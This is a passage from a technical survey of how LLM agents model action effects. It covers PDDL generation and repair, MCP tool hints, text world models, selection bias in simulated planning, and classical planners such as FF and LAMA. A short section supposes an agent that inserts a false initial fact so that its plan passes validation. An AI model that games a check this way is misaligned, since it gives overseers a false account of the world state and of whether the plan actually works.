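Both models date from 2024, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still cited. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, August 2026), a survey, cites the range of 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. But the benchmark's prompt included the finished domain file, and the models only had to write the problem file, so the benchmark did not test whether a model can describe the effects of actions. Many of the errors were also rather superficial. The models repeatedly declared types for objects although the blocks and balls domains have none, and accuracy rose considerably when the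 researchers ignored this mistake.

### Repair with feedback

Systems from 2026 let the language model revise its PDDL after a parser, planner or simulator detects a problem. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious of these because it also writes the domain file, starting from a short description that names the actions but omits their preconditions and effects.

PDDLCoder is itself an LLM agent that chooses which tool to use at each step. An editing tool rejects any change that introduces a syntax error. A planner searches for a plan for up to a minute and, if the task is unsolvable, reports details such as which actions have impossible preconditions. A second language model then critiques the plan. It is given the prose and the plan but not the PDDL, so that it assesses whether the steps make sense rather than whether the code looks right. The agent has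 at most 50 rounds.

The researchers then ran the final plans in a simulator that PDDLCoder could not access. PDDLCoder solved 95 of 106 problems (89.6%) with DeepSeek v4 Flash. The researchers also tested versions of PDDLCoder with parts removed.

| Version | Solved | Plan failed in simulator | No plan found | Invalid PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 95 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Without the critic | 73 | 28 | 2 | 3 |
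| File editing only, no feedback | 68 | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| Same tools in a fixed order | 60 | 25 | 2 | 19 |

Feedback from the parser and planner fixed most of the invalid and unsolvable files, but many of the repaired files produced plans that failed. The critic made a larger difference, mainly in a puzzle about coloured rings on pegs, where success fell from 93% to 40% without it. The models tended to leave out the precondition that a robot can't pick up a ring with another ring on top of it, which people rarely state.

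The best earlier translation system solved 45.3% of the problems with the same language model. Prompted to reason step by step and write the plan itself, the model solved 74.5%, slightly more than PDDLCoder did without its critic. On these problems, writing a formal model was better than planning directly only when a critic also checked the formal model's meaning. Results also depended heavily on the language model. Gemma 4 31B solved 65 problems and Llama 4 Scout solved none. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

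The 25% and 90% results are not comparable as rates of correct translation, because Planetarium compares the files, whereas the PDDLCoder test runs the plans. A faulty model can still produce a working plan. For example, a move action without its delete effect would pass the PDDLCoder test on the two files.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, separated the effects of repair and training. Their models write only the problem file. If the parser or planner rejects it, the system turns the error report into instructions for a small edit, up to five times. In one example, the file for a delivery problem omits a road between two places. The file parses, but the truck can't move. Adding the road makes the problem solvable.

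Most of the improvement came from training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of parseable files for which the planner found a plan rose from 9.7% to 80.1% after training on examples, and repair raised it only to 80.7%. Across the four models tested, repair added between 0.6 and 7.9 percentage points. The largest gain was with GPT-OSS-20B, where repair only made up for a drop caused by training. This kind of repair also begins only when there is an error to report, so a goal that omits notes would never trigger it.

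### Repairs that invent facts

Planner feedback can even make a model worse. Suppose a plan omits make-folder, and the validator reports that archive doesn't exist when the first move needs it. The agent could add the missing step to the plan or add `(present archive)` to the initial facts. With either change the plan passes validation, but the added fact is false, and the agent will discover this only by looking at the disk or trying the move.

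*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines validation with execution. A model takes images of a simulated household, writes the objects and facts it recognises into a PDDL problem file, and proposes a plan. The system checks the plan with a validator and then carries it out. A failed attempt to pick up an object can show that it is not graspable, which the images did not reveal. SCOPE uses feedback from both the validator and execution to correct the facts and the plan, and stores recurring mistakes for later tasks. It does not revise the action descriptions.

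Zhan and colleagues found that a classical planner could find a valid plan using the resulting file 80.2% of the time with feedback from execution alone, 86.5% with validation alone and 92.6% with both. The share of goal conditions that the agent achieved was between 80% and 82% in all three cases. Even with both kinds of feedback, the file contained only 62.6% of the facts that count as relevant in the benchmark. Without any of this feedback, the share of facts that contradicted the simulator rose from 3.7% to 9.9% in one of the two simulated environments.

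SCOPE outperformed other systems mainly when the world changed independently of the agent. In the simpler scenes of that environment, when only the agent's actions changed anything, SCOPE completed 88.2% of tasks, slightly less than the 90.1% completed by a rival built around a classical planner. When new objects and dependencies kept appearing, SCOPE still completed 87.6%, while the rival completed 56.3%. All the systems used GPT-4o, so the comparison shows more about their designs than about what current models can achieve.

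### What tool descriptions contain

Most LLM agents have only descriptions of their tools, not PDDL. Many of these tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a server to offer tools to an agent. Under the current MCP specification (*Tools*, 2026), each tool has a name and metadata describing its schema. For a file-moving tool, the schema might require a source and a destination, both as text. Checking a call against this schema catches a missing argument, but the schema doesn't specify that the file will disappear from its old folder, or what happens if the destination already holds a file of the same name. The tool's prose description may include this information.

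In March 2025, MCP's maintainers introduced a few optional fields about effects. The Model Context Protocol team (2026) described four yes-or-no hints in a post.

| Hint | Question it answers | Value if the server gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No |
| Destructive | If it makes changes, can they destroy something and not just add to it? | Yes |
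| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| Open-world | Does it deal with outside entities? | Yes |

The read-only hint is the most informative for a planner because, if it is true, the tool has empty add and delete lists. The destructive hint indicates that something may be lost but not what, so a planner cannot compute the next state from it. A fixed yes or no also cannot express a conditional effect. For example, moving report into archive destroys something only if archive already contains another file called "report".

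The maintainers state that a client, the program through which the agent reaches the server, must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files. Many honest servers provide no hints, and although the default values assume the worst, clients differ in how strictly they apply them. The maintainers recommend using the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Where safety depends on what a tool actually does, they recommend relying on measures such as sandboxing, which confines the tool to an isolated environment.

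According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, removes sessions. A server that needs to keep information between calls must therefore issue an explicit handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. The handle shows one thing that a tool's effects may depend on, but not the effects themselves. The charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group on tool annotations lists the same four hints and six separate proposals for changing them. The group is considering whether to work out some hints at run time, which could allow a server to mark a move as destructive only when it would overwrite a file.

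## How language models predict the effects of actions

A tool's description rarely covers everything that a call will change, so the language model behind an LLM agent has to predict the rest. In the simplest tests of this ability, the model gets a state and one or more actions and must predict what will be true afterwards. This is progression with the state and actions described in ordinary language, and it doesn't require the model to find a plan.

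### Questions with computed answers

Weinan He and colleagues published TRAC, an early test of this kind, in 2023. Its questions are all about Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a robot stacks blocks on a table. Each question requires the model to determine whether a statement is true after a few actions, whether every action in a sequence is possible, or whether the sequence reaches a goal.

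*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) has 3,498 test questions about sequences of 1, 10 or 19 actions in eight planning domains. A classical planner produced the sequences and a logic program computed every state along the way, so the correct answers come from a formal model. Some questions are true-or-false, and others need a free answer, such as a list of everything that is true of a particular truck after the actions.

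On the free-answer questions, GPT-4o averaged 60% accuracy after one action and 57% after 19, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22% to 12%. GPT-4o's results depended more on the type of question than on the number of actions. After 19 actions, it correctly answered 77% of the questions about the effects of the last action, 42% of those about which actions were possible, and 10% of those that required a number.

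In long sequences, accuracy stayed about the same on facts that actions change directly but declined on facts that no action can change, such as which locations are connected. Handa and colleagues suggest that models overlook these facts because they don't appear in any action's effects. A planning program leaves them in its stored state, but a language model has to find them again in an increasingly long text.

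The researchers added indirect effects to a small part of the test. In Blocksworld, for example, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. GPT-4o gave no correct free answers to these questions, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 18.4%. The published percentages and standard errors imply that o1-preview got seven of 38 questions right, so its score is imprecise. GPT-4o scored zero partly because a free answer has to list every relevant fact, and it often left out the indirect ones. It scored between 57% and 81% on true-or-false versions, where guessing would give about 50%.

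### One model call per action

In *ProRAC* (November 2025), Wu and Liu tested whether models do better if they process the actions separately. Their system uses a language model for every step. One call extracts the initial state, the list of actions and the question. Then, for each action in order, the model receives the current state and a prose description of the preconditions and effects, checks whether the action is possible, and returns the new state of every object. A final call compares the question with the last state.

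Wu and Liu tested ProRAC with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024. All three scored 100% on the TRAC questions with ProRAC, while GPT-4o scored between 89% and 97% without it. Scores without ProRAC were lower on ActionReasoningBench. The table shows average accuracy over seven of the benchmark's domains, with a plain prompt and with ProRAC.

| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
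|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions are possible? | 81% → 93% | 76% → 84% | 86% → 95% |
| What did the last action change? | 78% → 95% | 71% → 67% | 79% → 97% |
| What is true of one object? | 84% → 95% | 79% → 79% | 85% → 95% |
| What is true of the whole state? | 76% → 84% | 68% → 69% | 75% → 84% |

These scores are not comparable with those of Handa and colleagues, because Wu and Liu first corrected labelling errors in the benchmark. The method needs a fairly capable model, since each call builds on the state that the previous call returned, including any mistakes. In a domain about visiting locations on a grid, the method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on whole states from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu think the long list of connections between locations made each update harder.

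They also matched common errors to the three classical problems:

- **Frame problem:** after an action, the model changes the state of an object that the action did not affect. With the files, this would be like notes leaving the work folder when the agent moves report.
- **Ramification problem:** a robot takes a block off another block and puts it on the table. The model records that the moved block is on the table and clear, but not that the block underneath is now clear as well.
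- **Qualification problem:** the model adds a precondition that is not in the description and concludes that a possible action is impossible. GPT-4o-mini did this most often.

These errors only loosely match the classical problems, which are about how to write a complete and compact description, because the models had a description and misapplied it. A program that applies add and delete lists makes none of these errors, so ProRAC is mainly useful when somebody has described the actions in prose but not in a formal language.

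### Text world models

An agent can use the same ability to predict the result of an action it has not taken yet. Li and colleagues, in their survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define a text world model as a function

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state that the agent can see at step t and aₜ is a proposed action. The output ŝₜ₊₁ is a text describing what would follow, such as a web page, the output of a command or a user's reply. M can be a language model with a suitable prompt, a model trained on recorded interactions, or a program.

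Unlike the transition function γ of classical planning, M also returns a text for an inapplicable action, and the correct text is then the error message. γ also takes the complete state as input, while M does not. For example, if the agent has never listed the archive folder, its observations don't determine whether moving report there would overwrite another file. Many text world models take the whole interaction history as input, which recovers some of the missing information but not facts the agent never observed.

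### The whole state or only the change

A text world model can write out the entire next state or only what the action changes. Suppose the folder "work" holds 100 files and the agent moves one of them, "report", to the folder "archive". To predict the whole state, the model has to repeat the locations of the other 99 files, and it can drop or alter any of them while copying. To predict only the change, it has to write that "report" is now in "archive" and no longer in "work". Ordinary code can then update the stored state, as STRIPS did.

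Predicting the change thus avoids the frame problem the same way planning languages do. As with those languages, though, the code can't distinguish an effect that the model left out from one that doesn't exist.

According to Li and colleagues, predicting the whole state suits text games and short program outputs, especially when the simulation has to continue from the predicted state. Predicting only the change suits web pages, because their descriptions run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) but a typical click alters only a few elements. DynaWeb, a system for training web agents, combines the two methods by having a model describe the change in words, then applying that description to the old page to reconstruct the new one.

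### How errors add up

The survey's figure of about 99% accuracy per step in simple text environments comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025). In *From Word to World*, they trained two small open models on tens of thousands of recorded runs per environment. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task was complete. The table compares one of the trained models with two larger models given only three examples in the prompt.

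| Environment | Qwen2.5 7B, trained | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | GPT-5, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 77.0% | 67.1% |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | 98.6% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 79.1% | 56.7% | 65.9% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 48.9% | 0% | 0% |

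The 99% figure therefore applies only to models trained on the environment they predict, in the two easiest environments. In those two, the predictor also received a full description of the initial state, which can include objects the agent hasn't found yet.

If each prediction is correct with probability p and errors are independent, then n predictions in a row are all correct with probability pⁿ.

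| Accuracy per step | All 10 steps correct | All 50 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99.87% (ALFWorld, trained) | 98.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 98.6% (SciWorld, trained) | 86.8% | 49.4% |
| 79.05% (WebShop, trained) | 9.5% | Less than 0.001% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that p is constant. More sequences are entirely correct than it predicts if most errors occur in a few difficult tasks, and fewer are if accuracy falls as the history grows longer. The formula also doesn't describe what happens after the first error. Later predictions start from a wrong state, so one misplaced file can lead to several more mistakes. But a mistake about notes is harmless if the goal concerns only report.

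In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues also measured how much these errors matter in practice. They let agents complete tasks entirely inside the trained predictor, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The replays succeeded 96% as often as agents acting directly in the real environment for ALFWorld, 91% for SciWorld, 92% for TextWorld and 67% for WebShop. TextWorld did well despite its low accuracy per step because accuracy was measured by exact match, which counts a differently worded description of the same state as an error. In WebShop, the predictor had to make up search results. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's relative success rate rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

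In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how errors build up in newer models. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. The models received every player's orders and predicted five boards in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol scored 96.4% on the units of the fifth board when given the true fourth board, but 83.4% when building on its own predictions. For Qwen3 8B, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on recorded games, the score fell only from 97.9% to 94.1%. These scores are inflated because most units stay where they are. Predicting no change scores 81.5% after one step, although it gets the whole board right only 1.7% of the time.

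### Real software and missing information

Real software is harder to predict than text games. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) introduced a test with 2,170 steps from runs of LLM agents in terminals, code repositories, search engines, phones and other environments. The model being tested predicts the environment's response to each action, and GPT-5.2 grades the prediction from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the real response. Content the model can work out, such as the result of a calculation, has to match exactly, but a process ID only has to look plausible.

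GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 54.6. The Qwen Team's largest model, trained specifically for such predictions, scored 58.7. These scores are grades, not percentages of correct predictions. Every model did worst on search results, where the best score was 37.8.

Better reasoning can't solve all of this, because a model can't work out the contents of a file it has never seen. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the predictor inspect the real environment with read-only tools before answering. To predict the effect of moving the file report, the predictor could list the archive folder to see whether it already contains a file with that name. It can also run short programs to compute the exact output, for instance when an action replaces a word throughout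 a document.

The predictor chooses each query after seeing the answer to the previous one. A customer's record may point to an account, which points to a policy, which contains an exception that decides the outcome. If such a chain has D links with K possibilities at each, following it takes at most D + 1 queries, while a system that must choose all its queries in advance may need on the order of Kᴰ. On three benchmarks of customer-service, app and office tasks, agents that chose among simulated attempts succeeded 40 percentage points more often, on average, with this predictor than with a single-prompt predictor. The method still has to predict the combined effect of several hypothetical actions, because the real environment stays in its initial state.

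### Simulating several actions and choosing one

An agent can simulate several candidate actions and take the one with the best predicted result. An early example is WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and colleagues introduced in 2024 for agents that use websites. A language model describes how each candidate action would change the page, and the system uses these descriptions to score the actions. Li and colleagues report in their survey that such descriptions worked about as well as predicted page code for short simulations, but that their quality fell fastest as simulations grew longer.

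Suppose an agent plans to move the files "report" and "notes" into a folder called "archive", but hasn't created the folder. On a Unix system, the usual move command would succeed but rename "report" to "archive". Moving "notes" the same way would then overwrite that file and destroy the contents of "report". If the model predicts this, the agent has a reason to create the folder first.

Simulation is most valuable before an action that the agent can't undo. In WebShop, checking out ends the task. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout first with a trained predictor and continue shopping if it predicted failure. With up to ten simulated checkouts per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%, GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 64%. Raising the limit to 50 did not reliably help, and four of the seven agents did worse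 than with a limit of ten.

An agent can perform worse with a poor predictor than with none. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary agent with one that simulated outcomes using a fixed, previously trained predictor. The simulating agent did worse in all eight comparisons, which covered two environments and two language models, with and without a memory of past actions. For instance, in ALFWorld without memory, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 46.3% of tasks as an ordinary agent and 39.6% with simulation.

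Their own system corrects its predictions as it works. When an outcome differs from the prediction, the system proposes a rule to explain it, but uses the rule only after further observations confirm it. With GPT-5.4 in the same setting, the system completed 76.1% of tasks, compared with 44.8% for a version that could not use learned rules.

### Training the agent to predict first

The agent's own model can also learn to predict outcomes while it reasons, without a separate predictor. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team trained a 35-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to predict how an environment responds to a single action. The model used no tools during this training. The team then tested it as an agent without further training, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

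When the model's reasoning contained an explicit prediction, that prediction agreed with the real response 69.9% of the time before training and 78.3% after. These figures exclude turns without an explicit prediction, and the trained model may have made its predictions at different points from the original one.

In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected messages to the list because the recipient was unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that a routing rule would be enough to deliver the messages, and it kept changing the routing until time ran out. The trained model predicted that the server would check its list of known recipients before any routing rule. The model added the addresses to that list, and the setup passed every test.

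Success rates also rose on six other benchmarks, including some with kinds of tools absent from the training. However, the comparison was with the same model before training, so reinforcement learning on a different reasoning task might have produced part of the same gain.

*WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to molecule design. The model predicts a molecule's properties before submitting it for evaluation, and its reward combines the molecule's quality with the prediction's accuracy.

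### Why the chosen action looks better than it is

Choosing among simulated actions has a weakness that grows with the number of candidates. Ni and colleagues demonstrated it in October 2026 using Diplomacy, a game in which players write their orders in secret and all orders are carried out together. The agent played against six opponents controlled by a program that imitates human players. Whenever the agent had to move its units, it considered up to ten sets of orders. A trained language model predicted the board after each set, and the agent chose the best one. The researchers measured the agent's gain in supply centres, the places on the map that players compete to hold.

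When the model received the opponents' orders as well as the agent's, the agent's real gain grew with the number of candidates and nearly matched the gain from computing each outcome from the game's rules. When the model received only the agent's orders, which is all an agent would know in a real game, the predicted gain still grew but the real gain hardly changed.

Suppose an agent estimates the value of each candidate action and picks the one with the highest estimate. Candidate i has a true value vᵢ, and the predictor estimates it as vᵢ + eᵢ, where the error eᵢ is zero on average. The estimate for a randomly picked candidate is then right on average. But the highest estimate may be high because the candidate is good or because its error happens to be large and positive, so the error of the chosen candidate is positive on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

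If all the candidates are really equally good, the winner's predicted advantage consists entirely of error. With independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one supply centre, the agent overrates the best of two candidates by 0.56 centres on average, the best of ten by 1.54 and the best of fifty by 2.25. The real gain is zero each time. More generally, if the true values are also normally distributed, with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the real share of the winner's predicted advantage is

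τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the two variances are equal, half of the advantage is real. Considering more candidates then improves the agent's results, but its expectations rise twice as fast.

An error that raises every estimate by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so the harm comes from errors that differ between candidates. Ni and colleagues found a likely source of these errors by replacing the agent's orders with different ones that led to the same board. Their two trained models wrongly predicted a difference in 52% and 60% of these cases when they weren't given the opponents' orders, and in 33% and 29% when they were. The trained models apparently predicted different opponent moves for different candidates, although the opponents couldn't see the agent's orders. This doesn't explain every error, because GPT-6-Sol, which had no training on the game, did worse when it was given everyone's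 orders.

The same selection can happen without opponents. If an agent compares ten scripts for clearing out an old folder, one that follows links and deletes files elsewhere may look the fastest and simplest if the predictor misses the links. The WebShop agents may have had a related problem. An agent that can simulate a checkout 50 times has 50 chances to wrongly predict a good result, and it goes ahead the first time it predicts one.

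Ni and colleagues recommend that agents consider a range of possible responses by other actors instead of predicting just one. Judging all candidate actions against the same set of responses should also remove some of the misleading differences between them.

Another safeguard is to test the action with the best predicted result. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a small model to predict the output of machine-learning programs, which can take hours to run. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best model that relied on prompting alone. The agent compares several programs by their predicted outputs and selects one. It then runs that program if the predictor's confidence is low or if the predicted score would be a new record, because predicted records are the most likely to be overestimates. The agent can test programs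 this way because running a disappointing one only wastes time, but it can't test a deletion this way unless it has a copy of the files.

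## How planners search for a plan

A planner with a formal action model computes the result of each action exactly, so it can't choose a plan because a prediction error made it look better than it is. Its difficulty is the number of possible states, which doubles with each added fluent. Even the states that an agent can reach soon become too numerous to examine. In the file example there are 5 reachable states with two files, 1,025 with ten and more than 10³⁰ with a hundred.

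### The worst case

Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input.

Polynomial memory is enough even though the shortest plan can be exponentially long, because the program never stores the whole plan. To find out whether state t is reachable from state s in at most N steps, it tries every possible state m as a midpoint and checks whether m is reachable from s in half the steps and t from m in the other half. It runs these two smaller checks one after the other in the same memory. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so with n fluents it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps, and about n rounds of halving reduce that to a single step. The program therefore needs to remember only a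 few states per round, but it can take a very long time. For the six fluents of the two-file task, it could make trillions of checks, even though there are only 64 states.

Planning can be hard even when the actions are simple. Bylander's result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one precondition and one effect, the exact difficulty is unknown. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, searched for sets of such actions that make the shortest plan as long as possible. The maximum is 29 steps with five fluents and 39 with six, and confirming the result for six took about two weeks of computation. The number of states doubles from 32 to 64 between these cases, so the longest plans seem to grow more slowly than the number of states, but nobody has proved that their length stays polynomial in the number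 of fluents.

Bylander found the results "not encouraging" for general-purpose planners. But they describe the worst case, and most tasks people give planners are much easier. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) observe in *The FF Planning System* that in almost all the standard test domains, a program written for that domain could produce a plan in polynomial time if the plan need not be the shortest. For example, a program written to archive files can create the folder and then move each file. A general planner has to discover what makes the task easy from the action descriptions alone.

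### Searching forward with an estimate

Forward search starts at the initial state and uses progression to compute the state each applicable action leads to. It keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet expanded, where expanding a state means computing all its successors. How long the search takes depends largely on which state it expands next.

A heuristic is a function h that estimates how many more actions a state needs to reach the goal. Many planners expand the state with the lowest value of

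f(s) = g(s) + W · h(s)

where g(s) is the number of actions taken to reach s, and the weight W is at least 1. With W = 1 this is the A* algorithm. A larger weight favours states that look close to the goal, which usually produces a plan sooner but may produce a longer one.

A* always returns a shortest plan if its heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the distance to the goal. Until the search ends, the list contains some state on a shortest plan, and that state's f is at most the length of that plan. A goal state reached by a longer route has a higher f, so A* selects the state on the shortest plan first. If an admissible heuristic is multiplied by a weight W, the plan is at most W times as long as the shortest.

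For a particular puzzle, a programmer can invent a heuristic by hand. A general planner has to derive one from the action model.

### Ignoring delete lists

The most influential way to do this is the delete relaxation. The planner ignores every action's delete list and estimates the cost of the resulting easier task. In the relaxed file task, when the agent moves a file to archive, the file also stays in work. Facts only accumulate, so an action stays applicable once it becomes applicable, and no action needs to occur twice. This only works if all preconditions are positive, so the absence of archive is represented by a separate fact, "archive is absent", which is true at the start.

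Every real plan also solves the relaxed task, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one. Its length is therefore an admissible heuristic, but computing it is NP-hard, because one action can help with several goals, which makes the best combination of actions hard to find. Planners therefore use estimates that are faster to compute.

In *Planning as heuristic search*, Bonet and Geffner (2001) estimate how many actions it takes to make each fact true, treating each fact separately. The estimate is 0 for a fact that is already true. For any other fact, they find the action that adds it and whose preconditions have the lowest estimate, then add 1 to that estimate. To get a single estimate for several facts, whether preconditions or goals, they add the separate estimates or take the highest.

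In the two-file example, "archive exists" takes one action, because make-folder is applicable immediately. "Report is in archive" and "notes is in archive" each take two actions, because the folder must exist before a file can be moved into it. The additive estimate is 2 + 2 = 4, which is too high because it counts make-folder twice, once for each file. The maximum estimate is 2, which is too low because it counts only the actions needed to archive one file.

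A third estimate, which Hoffmann and Nebel introduced, constructs an actual relaxed plan and counts its actions. The planner builds alternating layers of facts and actions:

1. The first fact layer is the initial state, in which only make-folder(archive) is applicable.
2. The second fact layer adds "archive exists", which makes both moves applicable.
3. The third fact layer contains both goals.

The planner then works backwards from the goals. It selects the two moves that achieve them, and make-folder once, because both moves need the folder. This gives 3 actions, which is the number actually needed.

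| Estimate | Two files | n files | Can it be too high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 2n | Yes |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | No |
| Relaxed plan | 3 | n + 1 | Yes |
| True cost | 3 | n + 1 | |

Only the maximum estimate guarantees that A* finds a shortest plan. Achieving a set of facts takes at least as many actions as achieving the hardest fact in the set, so this estimate is never too high. The relaxed plan gives the exact number in this task, but in others the quick backward pass may select more actions than necessary, which can make the estimate too high.

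The guarantee can require a lot of search. Once archive exists, the maximum estimate is 1 until the last file has been moved, so it is the same with one file left as with nine. As Bonet and Geffner note, A* with such a heuristic must expand every state whose f is below the length of the shortest plan. With ten files, that is 1,014 of the 1,025 reachable states. They saw the same exponential growth in a test domain where a robot carries balls between rooms.

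Each file the agent archives shortens the relaxed plan by one action. A planner that always expands the state with the lowest estimate would therefore go straight to the goal. With a hundred files, it would expand 101 states and generate about 10,000, out of more than 10³⁰.

### What the relaxation misses

Suppose the user also wants archive locked at the end. New folders start out unlocked, a move requires an unlocked destination, and the agent can lock a folder but not unlock it. If the agent locks archive before moving the files, it can no longer move them there, so even the relaxed task has no solution. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that a state with no relaxed plan has no real plan either, so it is a dead end and a planner can safely discard it.

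But some dead ends do have relaxed plans. If archive has room for only one file, the first move uses up the space and the second is impossible. Using up the space is a delete effect, which the relaxed task ignores, so both files fit and the estimate is still 3. A planner can waste a lot of time searching states like this because they all look close to the goal.

### HSP, FF and Fast Downward

Until the late 1990s, most researchers thought searching through states was a poor way to plan. That changed at the planning competition of 1998, where Bonet and Geffner entered HSP, a planner that used the additive estimate. It solved 82 of the 140 problems in the first round, while its three rivals, which used other methods, solved 63 or 64 each. HSP was often slower than its rivals, and its plans were often longer. It repeatedly moved to the successor with the lowest estimate, so it could get stuck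 and miss a plan that existed. A later version, HSP2, used a best-first search with a weight of 5 instead.

FF, Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, outperformed all other fully automatic systems at the competition in 2000. It uses the length of the relaxed plan as its estimate and the plan's first actions to choose which real actions to try. In the initial state of the file task, the only such "helpful action" is make-folder(archive). From each state, FF searches outward until it finds a state with a lower estimate, moves there and repeats the search. It never undoes these moves, so it can get stuck in a dead end. If that happens, it starts over with a slower search that considers every state.

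Fast Downward, which won the main non-optimising track in 2004, changes the representation before searching. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes how it replaces each group of mutually exclusive facts with a single variable. "Report is in work" and "report is in archive" become one variable, the location of report, with two values. The planner can drop the fact that work exists, because it never changes. The two-file task then has three variables with two values each, which allow 8 combinations instead of 64.

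This also makes it easier to see which parts of the task depend on which. Whether a file can change its location depends on whether archive exists, but not the other way round. Helmert calls the diagram of these dependencies the causal graph. Fast Downward's original heuristic used this graph to estimate, one variable at a time, how many actions a change would take, including the actions needed to change the variables it depends on. If the dependencies formed a cycle, the heuristic ignored some preconditions to break it.

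### Landmarks and LAMA

A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every valid plan. Richter and Westphal (2014), in *The LAMA Planner*, give the example of a box that has to go to another city by plane. Whatever route the trucks take, the box must at some point be at the airport, and later in the plane. These two landmarks divide the task into smaller ones. If there are two planes, "the box is in plane 1 or plane 2" is a landmark, but neither "the box is in plane 1" nor "the box is in plane 2" is a landmark on its own.

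Finding all landmarks is as hard as planning, so planners look only for those that are easy to detect. To test a fact that is not true at the start, a planner can remove every action that adds it and then try to solve the relaxed task. If the task has become unsolvable, the fact must be a landmark. Without make-folder(archive), for example, there is no relaxed plan for the two files, so "archive exists" is a landmark.

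LAMA, which builds on Fast Downward, estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks still to be achieved. In the two-file task, the three landmarks are the existence of archive and the two goals. The count can be too high when one action achieves several landmarks, so using it doesn't guarantee the shortest plan. LAMA also works out orderings between landmarks and uses them to determine which to aim for next and whether the agent has to achieve a landmark again after losing it.

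LAMA keeps separate lists for the landmark estimate and the relaxed-plan estimate and takes states from each in turn, so the search can still make progress when one estimate is misleading. After finding a first plan, it spends the remaining time searching for plans with a lower total action cost, using a lower weight each time. Each search restarts from the initial state, because continuing the previous one would mostly improve the end of the existing plan, and the poor choice may have been at the beginning.

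LAMA won its track at the 2008 competition, where actions had different costs and the aim was to find the plan with the lowest total cost within 30 minutes. Richter and Westphal later found that including these costs in the relaxed-plan estimate had hurt performance, and that in some domains a search that ignored cost solved far more problems. A planner guided only by cost can also follow long chains of zero-cost actions that bring it no closer to the goal.

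LAMA is still a common standard of comparison. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) mainly evaluates language models, but it also tests LAMA on the same 360 new tasks. LAMA solved 204, while DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, two winners from the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234. LAMA solved all 45 tasks about lifts but only 10 of 45 about painting floor tiles. A likely reason is that the painting robots can't cross a painted tile, so they can block their own way, and the relaxation ignores this kind of effect.

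### Searching backward

HSP and HSP2 spent more than 80% of their time computing estimates, because they recompute the estimate for every fact in each new state. Bonet and Geffner avoided this in a third planner, HSPr, which searches backward from the goal by regression. It stops when it reaches a set of conditions that are all true in the initial state. HSPr estimates every distance from that same initial state, so it needs to compute the estimates for individual facts only once for the whole search.

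An action is worth considering only if it adds at least one of the current conditions and deletes none of them. This excludes many actions that a forward search would try, such as moving unrelated files.

Backward search has a problem of its own, which is that it can produce conditions that no reachable state satisfies. Regressing the two-file goal through move(notes, work, archive) gives

{notes in work, archive exists, report in archive}

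If the planner now selects make-folder(archive) as the action before that, it gets

{archive is absent, notes in work, report in archive}

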